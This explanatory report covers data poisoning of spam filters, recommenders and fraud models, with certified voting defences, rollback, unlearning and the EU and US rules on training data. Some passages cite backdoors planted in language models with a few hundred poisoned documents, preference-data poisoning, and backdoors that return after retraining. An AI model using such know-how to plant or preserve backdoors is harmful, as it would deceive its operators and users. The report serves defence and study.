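### Guarantees from voting

Voting among models can guarantee a result even if the operator doesn't know who supplied each record. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, set it up as follows:

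1. A fixed formula assigns each record to one of *k* groups, using only the record's own contents.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each group.
3. The models vote on each new input, and the most popular answer wins.

A record that an attacker inserts goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has *n*<sub>2</sub>, and ties go against the winner, the number of insertions that can't change the result is

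$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

For the earlier 35-to-15 vote of 50 models, ρ is 19/2 rounded down, or 9. At worst, nine poisoned records change the vote to 26 to 24, and a tenth could produce a tie. Altering a stored record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, which can affect two groups, so the same vote is safe against only four altered records.

The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so nine records that can't reverse this vote might still reverse a closer one. It also doesn't mean the answer is right.

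Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of pictures. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the method still guaranteed a correct answer for half of the test pictures.

| Data | Training pictures | Models | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed insertions or deletions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
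| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

More models allow a bigger winning margin, but each one learns from fewer pictures. The larger number of models gave a slightly stronger guarantee on the easy digits, but the models became so inaccurate on the harder data that the guarantee got weaker.

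The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used 101 poisoned messages, far more than nine. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models is guaranteed against only 24 poisoned messages. To guarantee a result against 101, the operator would need at least 203 models that all agree. If 10,000 training messages were divided among them, each model would learn from about 49.

The 101 messages contained the same words and had empty headers, so the formula would put them all in one group. The attacker could avoid this by changing a word in each message, which would spread them by chance across about 43 of the 50 groups. The average poisoning rate would then be 1%, the same as in the original attack.

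Researchers have since improved the method in special cases. The original guarantee assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many it would take. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. An attacker must change three votes to force a tie, so the original method guarantees the result against two false labels. If changing each model's vote takes at least 20 false labels, the attacker needs at least 60, and the guarantee rises to 59.

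On CIFAR-10, the median number of false labels withstood was up to 26.5% higher for ten models with this calculation than for 1,000 models without it. That makes voting much more practical, since training 1,000 models takes a lot of computation. However, the guarantee covers only changed labels, not new records, so it protects better against an insider who relabels stored mail than against a spammer who sends more. The main results also assume neural networks of infinite width, which is a mathematical idealisation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe splitting and voting as the state of the art against poisoning in general.

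Much larger guarantees may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least *n* clean records to get an answer right, a training set of *N* records can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

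Voting may work better in practice than the guarantees suggest. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that altered 10% of the preference data used to train a small language model. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model but only 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models. But the attack came from a 2024 paper, and an attacker who expected a vote might do better.

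Voting can also protect models that learn from networks of payments or purchases. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each link in the network to exactly one group, so one false link affects only one vote. But a fraudster who makes 100 payments creates 100 links, which may be more than the guarantee covers.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains many recommender models on random samples of users and recommends the items they choose most often. If there are few fake users, many samples will contain none. PORE guarantees that at least *r* of a user's *N* recommendations stay the same, whatever ratings a given number of fake users submit. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender.

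PORE's guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds accounts. One test trained 100,000 models, each on a sample of 200 of the 943 users. A single fake user would leave 79% of the samples clean, but ten would leave only about 9%. The guarantee also offers little protection against attacks that promote a product. If it covers nine of your ten recommendations, the attacker's product can still be the tenth. Jia and colleagues claim protection only against attacks that aim to make recommendations worse overall.

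### Finding the records behind a bad decision

Suppose a poisoned filter passes its checks and a buyer finds a supplier's bid in the spam folder. If the filter counts words, an administrator can look up which words gave the bid its high spam score, then search the training mail for them. If the supplier's name scores 0.99 and appears in a hundred junk messages, the administrator has probably found the poison.

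A neural network has no list of word scores to inspect, so tracing its decisions requires a tool such as Poison Forensics (Shan et al., 2022). *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned training data and remove its effect.

### Going back to a clean version

The quickest repair is to restore an older model. Bursztein recommends building controls to delay or halt processing while staff investigate, and testing the emergency plan before anyone needs it.

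The previous model may be poisoned too. Suppose a mail service retrains every week and discovers in week 12 that the false reports began in week 3. The last clean model is from week 2, so its training data lacks ten weeks of new spam. If the false reports stay in the database, the next retraining will poison the model again.

The operator has to remove the poisoned records and retrain the model for the repair to last. This requires old versions of the dataset, with the labels used at the time, and the old code and settings. A shop that keeps only one table and overwrites it can't rebuild an earlier model or find out which later models used a certain account's clicks. Keeping every version is expensive, and the operator may have to delete a customer's data from all of them.

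Operators rarely find all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch can then restore the backdoor, because the model relearns it from the remaining poisoned records. If an operator finds 1,600 of 2,000 poisoned records, the 400 left are still more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language model tests.

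Partial removal helps more when the poison competes with honest records. In the SpamBayes example, removing 81 of the 101 attack messages would lower the word's score from 0.83 to 0.52. The filter ignores scores in that range, so the word would count neither for nor against the supplier's mail.

### Can a model unlearn poison?

Machine unlearning removes the effect of chosen records from a trained model without full retraining. Ideally, the result matches a model trained without those records. But if the operator misses some of the poisoned records, even perfect unlearning of the rest leaves their effect in place, as would retraining on the remaining data.

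Schoepf and Foster therefore tried to remove the whole backdoor using only the poisoned records the operator had found. Their method removed backdoors better than the one it builds on and reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

*MUBox* (2025) tested an easier case, in which the operator has already identified the poison. Results still varied a lot with the type and size of the attack. When the number of mislabelled pictures rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one unlearning method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy. An attacker can also interfere with the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned records that slow down later unlearning, so unlearning may save the operator little time over full retraining.

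This evidence isn't strong enough for an operator to rely on unlearning alone, especially because the MUBox tests used pictures rather than mail or payments. Many filters and fraud models are also small enough to retrain in full. Word-count filters such as SpamAssassin's can "forget" a message exactly. If an operator has split the data among 50 voting models, removing a record means retraining only one of them.

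### What a rollback costs

A mail service can hold incoming messages for a few hours while it switches filters. The delay annoys people, but no mail is lost. An older filter will let through more new spam. The service should also rescan spam folders for mail that the poisoned filter blocked, although recovering a message won't help a bidder whose deadline has passed.

A shop can replace its recommendations with a list of bestsellers in the meantime. If recommendations normally bring in €20,000 a day and the list brings in half that, the shop loses €10,000 in sales each day, which is expensive but predictable.

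Banks have the least time to wait because customers are standing at the till. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments an hour, 20 of them fraudulent and worth €300 each, and its model normally stops 18 of the 20. If the bank switches the model off and approves everything, it lets through another €5,400 of fraud an hour. If it declines everything, it blocks 9,980 legitimate payments an hour. An older model that stops 15 of the 20 would let through only €900 more fraud an hour than the current one. A bank with a tested older model ready can therefore replace a suspect one without waiting for proof of poisoning.

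## What laws require of training data in each domain

The tests, records and fallback models that limit the damage from poisoning are mostly voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires measures against data poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which leaves out spam filters, most recommenders and fraud models. Other rules on large platforms, fake reviews and banks address poisoned training data indirectly or not at all.

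| Rule | Whom it binds | Record or test it demands | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Documents on the data's origin and labelling, and measures against poisoning "where appropriate" | Operators and developers |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A yearly risk assessment that considers manipulation, and an outside audit | Operators |
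| US rule on fake reviews | Businesses that write, sell or buy fake reviews, and anyone who trades in fake followers or views | None | Attackers |
| US guidance on banks' models, 2026 | Nobody strictly, though supervisors wrote it mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets | None, but it recommends validation, monitoring and checks on suppliers | Operators |

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

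Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model is therefore a provider. Article 10 requires it to manage its training, validation and test data, including their origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Annex IV requires the bank to document the data's provenance, labelling procedures and cleaning methods such as outlier detection.

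A bank could do all of this and still train its model on poisoned data. If an insider changes 50 loan records from "defaulted" to "repaid", the data will be about as representative as before, and an outlier filter may not flag the changed records.

Article 15, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The same duty covers pretrained components, so it would apply to a backdoor in a downloaded language model. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

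Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but doesn't define that level. A provider therefore can't tell from the article whether a cap on each source or a vote among 50 models would be enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

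Another possible weakness is the requirement, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, that systems resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. That phrase describes a hacker better than a customer who files a false dispute, because the bank invites customers to file disputes. An employee who relabels records isn't a third party. A court might still count both the false dispute and the relabelling as data poisoning, which the article names separately.

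None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment and recruitment. An amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on July 27 and moved that date to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028.

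### The exemption for fraud detection

Annex III, point 5(b), classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" (SpringLex, 2024). A card-fraud model is therefore outside this category. It probably would be even without the exception, since it judges whether a payment is genuine, not whether someone will repay a loan.

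*Recital 58*, in the Act's introduction, is slightly narrower, referring to systems "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in financial services. Payment companies in the EU already have to monitor transactions for fraud, so their models should qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover systems with several uses. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, such a system is exempt if fraud detection is its main intended purpose. Models that detect money laundering usually stay outside the high-risk category too, unless the bank also intends them to assess creditworthiness.

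The law firm William Fry points out that AI for pricing life and health insurance has no exception for fraud detection, so it remains high-risk even if it also helps to detect fraud. A system used only for managing claims is outside that category.

Under the AI Act, a bank may have to protect its credit-scoring model against poisoning but have no such duty for its fraud model. This is odd from a security point of view, because criminals have more reason to attack the fraud model and the bank may retrain it every week. The Act's high-risk list reflects how badly a system's decisions can affect people's lives, and a refused loan usually matters more than a declined card. EU banks still have general duties to protect their data and computer systems under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

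Ordinary spam filters and shopping or music recommenders aren't on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so Articles 10 and 15 don't apply to them, however many people use them. The Commission uses spam filters as a standard example of minimal-risk AI. But the list does cover a recommender that decides who sees a job advertisement, because Annex III includes targeted job advertising under recruitment.

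### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act comes closer to covering recommenders. Its strictest rules bind the largest platforms and search engines, including YouTube and Amazon's store. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including how their recommender systems influence those risks. They must also consider intentional manipulation of the service, "including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation". The fake accounts and scripts used to poison recommenders fit this description.

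A platform must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, reduce the risks it finds and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. But the Act doesn't require the platform to record who supplied each click or to compare a retrained model with the previous one.

The manipulation also has to affect one of the systemic risks in the Act, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Using thousands of bots to push a candidate's videos before an election clearly qualifies. Consumer protection is one of the fundamental rights, so widespread fake reviews could qualify too, but one seller using 400 accounts to promote a kettle probably wouldn't.

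In the clearest enforcement so far, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's presidential vote, partly over the risk that coordinated fake activity had manipulated its recommender. Opening proceedings doesn't establish that TikTok broke the law, or that any fake activity changed a trained model. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned its paid "verified" badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it relates to fake accounts only indirectly.

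Article 23 of the Act has a more practical rule against abusive complaints. All but small platforms must warn people who frequently report content as illegal without any basis, and then stop processing their reports for a while. This resembles the trust weights a mail service could apply to spam reports. The rule covers formal notices and complaints but not one-star ratings, so it wouldn't have stopped the 4chan users who attacked CNN's app.

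Article 27 of the Act could slightly help attackers, because it requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations. Yang, Gong and Cai used companies' own publications to work out how to attack "also viewed" lists. But a general explanation reveals much less than a formula, and sellers and users have good reasons to want the explanation.

Email isn't an online platform under the Act, so none of these platform duties applies to Gmail's spam filter.

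### The US rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned several kinds of fake review in a rule that took effect on October 21, 2024. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. Star ratings without text count as reviews. A business also may not buy reviews of its own products if it knew or should have known they were false in these ways.

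Many of the paid Amazon reviewers studied by He and colleagues did buy the product, and the FTC explains that a reviewer who merely pretends to like something isn't misrepresenting their experience. The seller would still break a different part of the rule, which bans payment on the condition that a review be positive or negative. The ban covers both refunds in exchange for five-star reviews and payment for one-star reviews of a competitor.

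The rule covers much less of the false data that shoppers never see. It prohibits trade in fake followers, likes, views and plays, but only if people use these figures to judge someone's influence on social media. It probably doesn't cover false joint views on YouTube, or invented purchase histories that train a recommender to suggest a hose clamp after a caliper. The FTC might use its general powers against deceptive business practices, and prosecutors used the wire fraud law against Michael Smith over his fake listeners.

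Retailers that host reviews have almost no duties under the rule. FTC staff say a retailer should care about fake reviews but isn't liable for them if it didn't write or buy them, and doesn't have to investigate. A retailer can therefore train its recommender on reviews it suspects are fake without breaking this rule. It can also remove reviews it reasonably believes are fake, as long as it applies the same standard to positive and negative ones.

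EU consumer law also bans false reviews, but it goes further by requiring traders that display reviews to explain whether and how they check that the reviews come from real customers. A trader that says its reviews come from real customers must have taken reasonable steps to check. These checks could improve the training data, although the law is meant to protect people who read the reviews.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

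The FTC took its first known step under the rule on December 22, 2025, by sending warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to JD Supra's *Early Reviews Are In*.

The first two cases followed in spring 2026, as the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) recounts. In April, the FTC accused TruHeight, a seller of supplements that supposedly made children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews by its own employees. It also alleged that TruHeight gave customers free products in exchange for five-star reviews and used bots to run fake social media profiles. The company had bought more than 150 of these profiles, according to Truth in Advertising's description of the complaint.

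In May, the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a home-repair company. The FTC says the company created thousands of listings for businesses that didn't exist and used fake five-star reviews to outweigh real one-star reviews. A listing with ten one-star reviews would need 70 five-star reviews to average 4.5 stars. If a court treated each of the 70 as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.7 million.

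Actual payments can be much lower. The final order against TruHeight imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended all except $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. If TruHeight published 3,000 fake reviews, it paid $250 for each, though the settlement also covered its health claims. That is still far more than the few dollars a fake account costs, but two cases and ten letters give a careful seller little reason to expect punishment.

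The FTC only has to show that the fake reviews were deceptive, which is much easier to prove than poisoning. Neither case depended on whether the reviews had changed a recommender or search model.

### Guidance for banks' models

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It replaces both SR 11-7, the main guidance on models since 2011, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, including XGBoost fraud detectors, but not generative AI or simple fixed rules.

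The new guidance isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

Several of its recommendations would help against poisoning. Independent experts should be able to challenge a model and get it changed, and testing can include critically reviewing the quality and relevance of the data. Banks should also compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes. This comparison is less reliable for fraud, because unreported thefts count as correct approvals.

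The guidance also recommends validating a model before its first use, and says the timing of later checks depends partly on how often the model changes. It doesn't specify whether a bank that retrains every week should validate every new version, and it doesn't discuss attackers who deliberately corrupt the data.

Its advice on suppliers is more useful. Banks should validate the data and models they buy, find out what data the supplier used to develop the models, and keep monitoring the results. The supervisors acknowledge that a supplier may keep its code and data secret. In that case, a bank can test how the model behaves but can't search the training records for a backdoor.

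Supervisors may ask for more than the guidance suggests. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks about suppliers, data access and "kill switches" for AI. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have their own new set of AI questions and risk levels for examiners. The state questions and risk levels could matter for smaller banks, which the federal guidance mostly leaves to their own risk management.

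### Who pays when a model is wrong

Gaps in the law matter less when the operator loses money from its own mistakes. When a fraud model approves a fraudulent payment, the bank or merchant usually bears the loss, so both have a reason to improve the model even without a legal duty. But much of the harm from a wrongly declined payment falls on the customer and the merchant.

When a mail service's filter hides a supplier's bid, the service has less at stake because the loss falls on the supplier and the buyer. Laws on commercial email, such as the US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, mostly regulate senders and don't tell mail services how to protect their training data. The operator of a recommender system may even earn as much from a falsely promoted product as from the one it replaced.

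The argument for regulation is therefore strongest for mail and recommendations, but the best evidence of harm to a live filter or shop includes no measured loss from poisoned training data. A new duty would also cost honest operators money, and small mail services and shops would be least able to afford it. Its effectiveness would depend largely on the test it required, because a test of overall accuracy could easily miss a filter that blocks only one bidder's mail.
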